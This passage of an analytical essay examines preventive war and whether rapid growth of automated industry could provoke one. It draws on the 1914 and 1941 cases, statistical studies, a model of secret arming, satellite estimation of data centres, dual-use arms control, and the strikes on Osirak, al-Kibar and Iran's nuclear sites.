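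They would have been a weak reason by themselves. If Japan's chance of winning had equalled its share of the two navies' combined tonnage, that chance would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.23 in three years. Under Powell's condition, a shift of that size justifies war only if the fighting destroys less than about 15 percent of what is at stake, but Japan's leaders expected a long war.

Japan also could not reach the American factories that were causing its decline. It attacked the Pacific fleet to protect its conquest of Southeast Asia, and hoped to hold out there until the Americans tired of fighting. During the war, the United States built 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589.

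### Rises that brought no preventive war

By the usual historical estimates, the American economy was the same size as Britain's around 1870 and 2.3 times as large by 1913. Britain did not go to war to prevent this. In 1906 it accepted President Theodore Roosevelt's claim that the United States would police foreign investments in Latin America, although Britain was the largest investor there. It then began moving warships home from the Caribbean, according to 1914-1918-online. Britain was much more worried about Germany, which was building battleships just across the North Sea.

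China's rise was faster. It ranked 26th among trading nations in 1980, and by 2009 it was the largest exporter of goods and the second-largest importer. Its economy grew by around 10 percent a year over those three decades, compared with roughly 3 percent for the United States. American governments encouraged trade with China for much of that time, and later restricted its access to advanced chips. The United States had considered attacking China's bomb programme in the 1960s, but by 1980 China had been a nuclear power for 16 years.

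| Declining and rising state | How fast the balance moved | Nuclear weapons | Trade between them | What the declining state expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Russian troop trains up to 30% faster within about four years | Neither | Heavy; Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports | Many leaders thought war was coming anyway |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | US navy to double relative to Japan's in about 2.5 years | Neither | Heavy until the embargo | Many leaders thought war was coming anyway |
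| Britain and the United States, 1870–1913 | US economy doubled relative to Britain's in about 35 years | Neither | Heavy | Friction, but little fear of attack |
| United States and China, since 1980 | Chinese economy doubled relative to the US one about every 10 years until 2010 | Both | Heavy | Uncertain, and more hostile in recent years |

Trade does not explain why some of these rivalries led to war and others did not. Germany and Russia were close trading partners but still fought, and Japan's dependence on American oil gave it a reason to fight. Distance does not explain the difference either, since oceans separated three of the four pairs, including Japan and the United States. Nuclear weapons may well have kept the United States and China at peace, but this is the only case in which they were present, and the rivalry is ongoing.

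The cases in the table suggest that speed matters, since the two wars followed the fastest changes. But Germany rearmed very fast in the 1930s, and Britain and France did not attack when its troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, but still had to fight Germany three years later. Levy thinks the critical reason for Britain's restraint was that its leaders expected the shift in power to be temporary. Another political scientist, Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, thinks they also feared that a preventive war would divide people at home and leave an unstable peace.

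Leaders' expectations about a rival's intentions seem to matter most. German and Japanese leaders believed they would have to fight sooner or later and had only to choose when, while British leaders did not think that about the United States. Levy lists the belief that war is inevitable among the conditions that make a preventive attack more likely, along with a shift in power that is large, fast and permanent. He also expects a declining state to be more cautious when there are several great powers, because a war with one would leave it exposed to the others. Britain would have faced that danger in a war with the United States, and the United States and China would face less of it in a war today. But these few cases differ in so many ways at once that they support only tentative conclusions.

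### Counts of preventive wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, tried to find out how common such wars are by examining the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 with more than 1,000 battle casualties. Existing databases record who attacked first and which states were "revisionist", meaning they wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley reasoned that a state content with the status quo would start a war only if it feared what its opponent might do.

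On this rule, 15 of the wars were almost certainly pre-emptive or preventive, because a contented state attacked a revisionist one. Lindley counted none of the 53 wars in which a revisionist state attacked a contented one. The other 11 were unclear, so pre-emptive and preventive wars made up between 19 and 33 percent of the total. To narrow the range, Lindley compared the two sides' strength. Attackers in the 15 clear cases had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, while revisionists that attacked contented states had 70 percent. Most of the unclear cases looked more like the first group, so he settled on 23 wars, or 29 percent.

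The estimate is rough. The databases do not record how imminent a threat was, so Lindley could not separate preventive wars from pre-emptive ones. His rule counts the American war in Vietnam, as he admits, and leaves out every attack by an ambitious state on a contented one, such as Japan's in 1941, even if the attacker also feared decline. Because he starts from wars that happened, his figures cannot show how often a state saw a rival growing and did nothing.

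Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that the motive is often present but has no consistent effect on the probability of war. But *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* uses a statistical model to estimate how strong each state could expect its rival to become, and finds evidence that expected shifts in power lead to war. This approach makes sense because leaders act on forecasts, though the model's forecasts may differ from the leaders' own.

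Scholars also disagree about which pairs of states are most at risk. *Unfair fights*, a study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, finds that conflict is most likely when a much stronger state faces a weak one that is rising. States approaching equality were not especially dangerous. That would be mildly reassuring about two industrial powers of similar size, but it is hard to reconcile with Lindley's finding that fearful attackers were usually the weaker side. The findings may differ partly because Lindley's count includes pre-emptive wars, which a state may start because it feels cornered. Levy holds that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, but treats Japan as an important exception.

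The type of government may also matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argues that declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. Levy thinks this claim is too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant to start preventive wars. An elected leader who goes to war now has to deal with the consequences, but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor.

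Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was enough by itself, so he prefers to treat it as one cause among several instead of classifying wars as preventive or not. He also doubts that the usual statistics capture all the changes that leaders fear. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway was about to let Russia move many more troops east, and standard indices of national power do not reflect a new railway. An industrial explosion would show up in them more easily, since the index Lindley used includes iron and steel production and energy consumption.

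### How far past growth resembles yearly doubling

American aircraft production in the Second World War is probably the best-known example of a large industry growing roughly as fast as Binder forecasts. By the standard count, the United States made about 5,900 aircraft in 1939, 12,800 in 1940 and 26,300 in 1941, more than doubling its output each year. Production then rose by about 80 percent in each of the next two years, and by only 12 percent in 1944, when it reached 96,000.

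Record gives a more dramatic comparison for combat aircraft alone, in which US production rises from 1,400 in 1941 to 37,500 in 1944 and Japan's from 3,200 to 8,300. His 1941 figures look doubtful, because the United States was already making about five times as many aircraft of all kinds as Japan that year.

Even this burst of growth came more from changing what Americans made than from expanding how much they could make. Car companies switched to building bombers, and employers could hire from the roughly one in seven workers who were unemployed in 1940. The whole economy grew by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, which is close to doubling in five years. Growth slowed once the spare workers and factories were in use, whereas an automated industry could keep adding both.

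The programmes that German and Japanese leaders feared also had end dates. Russia was due to complete its railways and army reforms by about 1917, and the American ships on order were due to be in service by the mid-1940s. If a country's industry kept doubling every year, its rival could not expect the gap to stop growing by any particular date. By Levy's criteria, the size and permanence of such a shift would make an attack more likely. But he also finds that limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when the rival is about to cross a clear military threshold, and steady doubling would not provide such a threshold.

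## What rivals can see, and how secrecy invites attack

In 1914 and 1941 the declining states knew roughly how fast their rivals were gaining on them. A government watching a rival's automated factories could count the buildings, but it might have little idea how well the robots inside worked or how soon they could start making weapons. This kind of uncertainty can cause a war that better information would have prevented.

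### Arming in secret

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth. A nuclear bomb, for example, takes years to build. If a rival can watch the whole effort, it can attack before the bomb is ready. A state that knows this doesn't start, so power doesn't shift and nobody fights. War becomes a danger when a state can hope to finish the bomb before its rival notices.

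In the simplest version of the model, a target state and its rival divide a prize in each of two periods.

1. The target secretly decides whether to arm. Arming costs *k*, and the weapons are ready only in the second period.
2. If the target is arming, its rival finds proof with probability *s*. If the target is not arming, there is no proof to find.
3. The rival either attacks, which stops the weapons, or offers the target a share of the prize.
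4. In the second period, the target can demand a larger share if it has the weapons.

The discounted gain from arming is *G* = δ(*w*₁ − *w*₀). Here *w*₀ and *w*₁ are what the target could expect from fighting without and with the weapons, and δ is the weight that both states give to the second period. If *G* is no larger than *k*, arming is a waste of money. If *G* is larger than *k* but no larger than *C*, the total cost of a preventive war to the two sides, the target arms and its rival puts up with it. When *G* is larger than both, the target holds back only if

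(1 − *s*)*G* ≤ *k*

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If detection is certain, the left side is zero and the threat of attack always works.

If the condition fails, neither state can stick to one policy. A target that always armed would always be attacked, and a target that never armed would give its rival no reason to attack, which would make arming safe. So the target arms some of the time, and its rival sometimes attacks without proof. Suppose the prize is 100, *G* is 30, *C* is 20 and *k* is 5. The formulas in the online appendix by Debs and Monteiro then give these results:

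| Chance of finding proof | Target arms | Rival attacks if it finds no proof | Chance of war | Share of wars against a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 83% | 83% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 91% | 17% | 77% | 2% |
| Above 83% | Never | Never | 0% | None |

Better intelligence hardly reduces the danger of war until it passes the threshold, when the danger disappears. Below the threshold, a rival with better intelligence is more reassured when a search finds nothing, so it attacks less often without proof. The target takes advantage by arming more often. Real governments don't know *s*, so the change would be much more gradual. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that fairly good satellites make war unlikely.

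### Why effective strikes hit the wrong states

A longer version of the model repeats every year, and a strike prevents the target from arming for a set number of years. When a strike's effects last longer, the target arms less often, but the rival becomes willing to attack on weaker suspicion because it gains more from a successful strike. More of its attacks therefore hit a state that was not arming.

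The share of attacks that are mistaken can depend heavily on how long a strike prevents arming. Suppose both states value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, and new weapons would give the target another 30 percent of the prize every year. Arming costs 30 percent of one year's prize, war costs 40 percent, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of finding proof of arming. If a strike prevents arming for only one year, the target arms 31 percent of the time when it has the chance, and 69 percent of attacks hit a target that was not arming. If a strike prevents arming for ten years, the target arms only 3 percent of the time, and 97 percent of attacks are mistaken. The rival attacks about as often in both cases.

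The rival could instead pay the target not to arm. But a strike would bring the same security without payments, so paying becomes less attractive the longer the effects of a strike would last. Debs and Monteiro find that this can rule out a deal even between very patient states.

### Iraq in 2003

Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq. Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1991 and then obstructed the inspectors sent to dismantle it. The inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then American intelligence agencies had concluded, over the objections of the State Department's analysts, that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no sign that it was. The United States invaded two weeks later, and its own investigators later established that Iraq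 had not restarted the programme.

The model partly explains this. American leaders expected to win quickly and to settle the matter for good by removing Saddam Hussein's government. Given those expectations, even a moderate suspicion could justify an attack. Iraq could not prove that it was hiding nothing, especially after years of hiding things.

The political scientist David Lake objects that the Bush administration was not uncertain. In a passage quoted in the comments on Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, he writes that everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, the war looks more like a mistake than a calculated gamble. Another commenter says that several senior officials had wanted to attack Saddam since the 1990s.

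Iraq also differs from the model in that the model assumes a state that is not arming never produces misleading evidence. CIA analysts concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought to make artillery rockets were parts for uranium centrifuges. Factories could cause many more false alarms of this kind, because machine tools that make tractor parts can also make tank parts.

### Industry that grows for profit

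A company that builds a robot factory to make money has not decided to arm, so the threat of attack may not stop it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a target that is attacked loses only what it spent on arming, because its rival never offers it more than it could get by fighting. Deterrence therefore works only if *k*, the net cost of arming, is positive. A profitable factory has a negative *k*, so the condition for deterrence fails even if detection is certain.

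An attack would destroy the factories and kill people, so the threat of one would still have some influence on the rising state. But complying would require that state to give up most of its future income.

Ordinary economic growth has seldom caused this problem. As Kocher points out, the United States never saw Japan or West Germany as a military threat in the 1980s, although their economies had grown fast. Both had chosen not to build nuclear weapons or powerful armed forces. But they were also American allies, so they are poor guides to how the United States would treat an automated China.

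Debs and Monteiro's assumption that investments pay off late is more plausible. The years of heavy construction that Binder describes would give a rival time to notice and make threats. It is much less certain that a strike would then delay the rising state for long enough.

The model better fits the later decision to switch the factories from civilian goods to weapons, which would be a military choice. The switch might cost little, bring a large gain and take only months, and it could start with new instructions to machines already running. With *k* close to zero, only near-certain detection could deter it. A rival that doubted it would detect the switch in time might bomb the factories while they were still making civilian goods. Nearly all such attacks would be mistaken in Debs and Monteiro's sense, because the target would not yet have begun to arm.

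A state may also see a rival's military build-up and still not stop it. When the article appeared, Kocher expected that the United States could deter China from building a navy able to operate worldwide, because the work would be easy to see and take decades. China has since openly built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the United States has not attacked. In the model's terms, it looks like the losses from war would have outweighed the gains.

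### What outsiders can measure

Data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, show how much outsiders can learn about an industrial site. The computers give off so much heat that most large centres need cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

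Analysts can do this in a rival country too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia can supply its computers with 170 megawatts and has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, analysts judged in August 2026 that one new building there was running, partly because spinning fans had left coloured smears in the satellite image.

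The method has produced some large errors. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because analysts had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. As of December 2026, its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Many smaller sites are missing, and for some of the sites in the database, Epoch AI does not know which company uses the computers.

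The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite imagery useful for checking companies' claims, though the images cannot show the chips inside a building. At the two sites it studied, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not fully match the companies' announcements. It is harder to tell what the computers are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without much better information about who has it.

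A robot factory would be harder to assess than a data centre. It would not need rows of giant coolers, and from above it might look like any other factory. Because it would have few workers, analysts could not judge how busy it was by counting cars in the staff car park.

Rivals could learn more about the industry as a whole. Doubling output would take roughly twice as much metal and energy, and both are hard to hide on that scale. China imports more than a billion tonnes of iron ore a year, mostly from Australia and Brazil, so the sellers know how much it receives. Ore carriers broadcast their positions, and new power stations show up in satellite images long before they produce electricity.

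Analysts can also estimate an industry's output from its chokepoints. Epoch AI, for example, forecasts Huawei's production of AI chips from its supply of the fast memory the chips need. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. A government could estimate robot production the same way if the robots depended on a few kinds of bearing, magnet or chip.

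| What a rival would want to know | Where it could look | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many plants there are | Satellite images, building permits | What each plant makes |
| How much energy they use | Power stations, power lines, fuel imports | How much goes to other users |
| How much metal they use | Customs records, ship movements, visible stockpiles | Domestic mining, recycling, hidden stocks |
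| How many robots there are | Sales figures, trade statistics | How many work, and how long they last |
| How good the software is | Spies, stolen files, products on sale | Whether better software exists in private |
| How much capacity is idle | Power use and freight over time | How fast a plant could run in an emergency |
| Whether plants will switch to weapons | Spies, intercepted messages | Almost everything until it happens |

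Rivals would find it hardest to learn how efficient the factories were, and misjudging it can have large effects. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It did so because its analysts had overestimated how efficient Soviet arms factories were, and so underestimated what the weapons cost, not because they had discovered a huge number of new tanks.

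With automated industry, efficiency also determines the speed of growth. If better software and fewer defective parts let a country's factories double their output every year instead of every 18 months, after five years they would produce 32 times as much as at the start instead of 10 times. At first, the faster-growing industry might look the same from space as the slower one. Even a good estimate of present capacity would soon be out of date, since an industry that doubles every year grows by about 40% in six months.

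### When civilian and military uses look alike

Governments often refuse to let outsiders inspect a factory, even when outsiders cannot otherwise tell what it is for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain why. They rate technologies on two qualities. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how its owners develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

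An arms control agreement needs close inspection when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also in use everywhere, close inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where arms control nearly always fails. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but it falls outside the dead zone because an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's other forces.

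Weapons can become easier or harder to tell apart from civilian technology over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons once ordinary spacecraft could approach and dock with others, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

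Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support the theory. Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Of these five, only biotechnology has a treaty, which covers biological weapons and has no system for checking compliance. Motor vehicles are weaker evidence because nobody seems to have tried very hard to limit them.

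The study deliberately leaves out the means of production, including factories. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of the technologies they left out would be in the dead zone, but they do not treat this as evidence for their argument, because governments have had little to gain from limiting those technologies. An industrial explosion could give governments a great deal to gain from limiting factories, without making the factories any easier to inspect.

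Vaynman and Volpe also give an example close to this case. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones and let inspectors into civilian drone factories to check compliance. The inspectors would learn how the factories work and where their weak points are, and their government could use this knowledge to plan sabotage or bombing. A rising state that feared a preventive strike would have good reason to keep inspectors out, and its rival might take the refusal as a sign that the rising state was hiding something.

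In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to bring more weapons into the dead zone. Warships without crews need no cabins or life support, so they may look like cargo ships. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to keep military systems visibly different, for instance by requiring separate hardware. Governments might also confine weapons production to special plants. But Vaynman and Volpe think such rules can last only if a cheat could not keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it. A cheat whose industry doubled every year could gain a great deal in a few months.

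### Whether a slow or a fast change is more dangerous

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other in repeated crises. A faster and more open race would shorten the period of uncertainty. She also hopes that AGI could help by forecasting how each side would react in a crisis.

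Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter in Kreps and colleagues, thinks speed is the danger. The superpowers took years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to set up the talks and hotlines that went with them. With AI, the balance could change within weeks or months. A government that believed it was about to lose its deterrent might attack on incomplete information. Brundage thinks a huge gap in economic growth rates is one change that could prompt such an attack.

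Kreps's comparison does not fit her argument very well. The crises she describes came after the bomb had arrived, so a powerful technology's arrival evidently does not end uncertainty about how a rival will use it. Her case also depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and companies could follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of their computing facilities, but in a fierce race they would have good reason to reveal less.

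Brundage seems closer to right about factories. Slow growth would keep a rival suspicious for longer, but it would also give the rival more time to check its suspicions before acting. Physical industry is easier to observe than AI research, which Kreps describes as hidden in code and private data. A rival would probably notice an industrial explosion during the years of construction, but it might still be arguing about what the factories were for when they started to double.

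## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Israel carried out the only two that were surprise attacks in peacetime, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq responded by starting a much larger programme in secret, while Syria is not known to have rebuilt. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran twice, on a far larger scale.

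### A reactor that was not yet running

Bomb-makers need either plutonium, which forms in uranium inside a running reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which contains much more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. Iraq first tried for plutonium. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a reactor that could have made enough for five to eight bombs a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France refused, and sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much worse at producing plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

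Israel first tried other ways to stop the project. Its diplomats asked France and the United States to halt construction. In April 1979 its agents bombed the reactor's core while it was waiting in France for shipment, but only damaged it. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. Iranian jets hit the site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage.

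On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012) traces the timing to intelligence reports that the reactor would soon start up. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, told the public that "later may be too late". Bombing a running reactor would also have risked spreading radioactive material towards Baghdad, so the expected start-up gave Israel a kind of deadline that a growing industry does not provide.

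*The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, reports that the bombs destroyed the containment vessel and the control room but did little or no damage to many underground parts. It estimates that France could have rebuilt the reactor in one to three years, though France never did.

How much the raid achieved depends partly on how soon the reactor could have produced a bomb. The CIA estimated that it could produce 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq would therefore have needed less than eight months to produce that much on the Israeli estimate and five years on the CIA's, even if nobody had interfered.

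Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed if Iraq had used the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited at least monthly and would probably have installed cameras. The reactor would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

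Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident in the inspections. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid, saying the building was unsafe, and critics pointed out that a wartime blackout could make cameras useless. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the agency later accounted for all the fuel. This seems a good answer as long as France was willing to act on what its technicians saw and lose a valuable customer. The evidence on that is mixed. France sent about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980, and decided to insist on a safer fuel only in December 1981, six months after the Israeli raid.

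### What Iraq did next

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, and concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor both helped and harmed Israel's cause. The raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The study describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025). According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq wanted Osirak for training, in case it could later get a better reactor that inspectors did not watch, and never meant to make its plutonium there.

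That changed within three months. According to a 2010 article by Braut-Hegghammer, quoted by the New Statesman, Iraq set up a secret weapons programme in September 1981 with its own organisation, staff and money, and clear orders from Saddam. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Reiter writes that Saddam told Jafar Iraq would need a deterrent against further Israeli attacks.

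Reiter reports that Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The later figures resemble what United Nations inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that Iraq employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and that the people and equipment it used between 1981 and 1991 were worth $5 billion to $10 billion. So the $10 billion is probably the high end of an estimate for the whole decade and a poor guide to spending in any one year, though the increase in staff was still very large.

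Iraq also learned to hide its nuclear work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, taught the Iraqis to spread out and disguise their plants and to block the heat that could reveal them. It also showed them how to build walls that would blow outwards in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

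Iraq hid its secret nuclear programme well. In June 1983, almost two years after the programme began, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and expected any covert attempt to buy nuclear material to fail. Inspectors discovered the programme's scale only in 1991. The strike seems to have sharply reduced the attacker's chance of detecting a new attempt, whereas Debs and Monteiro's model assumes that a strike leaves that chance unchanged. The surprise of 1991 made it easier for American officials to believe in 2003 that Iraq was hiding another programme.

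There is some doubt about when Iraq began trying to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist, wrote in his memoirs that Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979, which would mean that the raid expanded a programme instead of creating one. But Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written with Hamza came to think that he exaggerated. The Duelfer Report, the American investigation that followed the 2003 invasion, is also consistent with a slower change. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), it finds that the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor had pushed Iraq into a more secret uranium programme "by the mid-1980s".

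In August 1981, the US State Department judged that Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a bomb (quoted in The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, 2021).

### Whether the raid bought useful time

Many Israeli and American officials consider Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor a success. The Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025) quotes Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israel's military intelligence, as writing in June 2025 that "we eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Iraq's secret programme after the raid was many times larger than the one before it.

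Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official whom Reiter quotes, argues more cautiously that the raid only delayed Iraq, but by long enough that Saddam had no bomb when the United States and its allies went to war with him in January 1991. In his account, defeat and inspections then ended the programme for good. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter regards as the raid's best defender, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was too difficult for its engineers.

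By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was within 18 to 30 months of having enough through another method, which separates the uranium with magnets. If the raid delayed Iraq by even three years, then without it Iraq could have had enough uranium for a bomb by about August 1990.

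Reiter doubts that the attack on Osirak set back Iraq's nuclear programme. Tamsett's contrary argument assumes that the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Foreign companies kept selling Iraq what it needed after the attack, including West German centrifuge technology. By 1991, Iraqi scientists had still not worked out how to make the explosive charges and several other parts that any nuclear bomb requires, so Reiter thinks Iraq would not have had a weapon by then even without the attack.

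A strike can even bring a bomb closer. Suppose a programme needs 12 years of work at its present pace, and a strike after four years destroys everything done so far. The bomb was eight years away and is now 12 years away at the old pace, but only six if the government doubles the pace. In this example, the strike brings the bomb closer if the pace rises by more than half. Iraq increased its number of scientists 17-fold, though the pace of work certainly rose by less than that, and Braut-Hegghammer describes the new programme as grossly inefficient.

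Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits this evidence better than Yadlin's or Reiter's. The raid closed off a route to the bomb that would have been hard for Iraq, and gave Saddam a reason to pursue another route much more seriously. Then he invaded Kuwait, which led to the war that exposed the programme. Israel could not have foreseen this in 1981. Fields thinks that without the invasion Iraq might well have been able to build a bomb by the mid-to-late 1990s.

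### Why Syria did not rebuild

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with help from North Korea. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the bombing itself that September, before the reactor had started up.

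Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had stood there from the IAEA. It denied that the building had been a reactor, though the agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. Few governments criticised the attack. Israel did not officially admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating.

The attack was much like the one on Osirak, so the different outcome probably has to do with differences between the two countries. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief, that the effect of a strike depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state that has only just started may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state with more experience may give up or rebuild. One that has mastered every step, from uranium ore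 to bomb material, can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a strong interest in doing so.

Nobody has found signs that Syria tried to rebuild its only reactor in the four years between the raid and the start of the civil war in 2011, after which rebuilding would have been almost impossible. This may be because Syria could not have built the reactor alone, and inspectors and several intelligence services were watching for a second one. Iraq in 1981 already had hundreds of nuclear scientists and a large oil income. The explanation for Syria is inferred from its circumstances, without testimony from its leaders of the kind that Braut-Hegghammer had for Iraq.

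### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran prepared for such an attack. Talbot (2023) notes in *Israel's Begin Doctrine* that Iraq and Syria each had one site that was easy to hit, and that Iran learned from this and spread its facilities over many places. Iran also built the enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain.

By early 2025 Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its allies in Lebanon. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, March 2025) reported that many Israelis saw this as a unique opportunity to destroy the nuclear programme or at least set it back. Israel attacked on 13 June, starting a 12-day war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that Israel killed Iran's three most senior military officials and the commander of its missile forces, and that the first day's strikes also hit air defences, missiles and nuclear sites.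 Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* reports that at least 14 nuclear scientists are believed to have been killed. On 22 June the United States dropped its largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex near Isfahan.

People with a stake in the answer gave very different accounts of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme. President Donald Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, claims that the strikes "effectively crippled" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the American military's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and in July a Pentagon spokesman put it at up to two years. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, accepted that the damage was severe but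 thought that Iran could resume enriching uranium within months.

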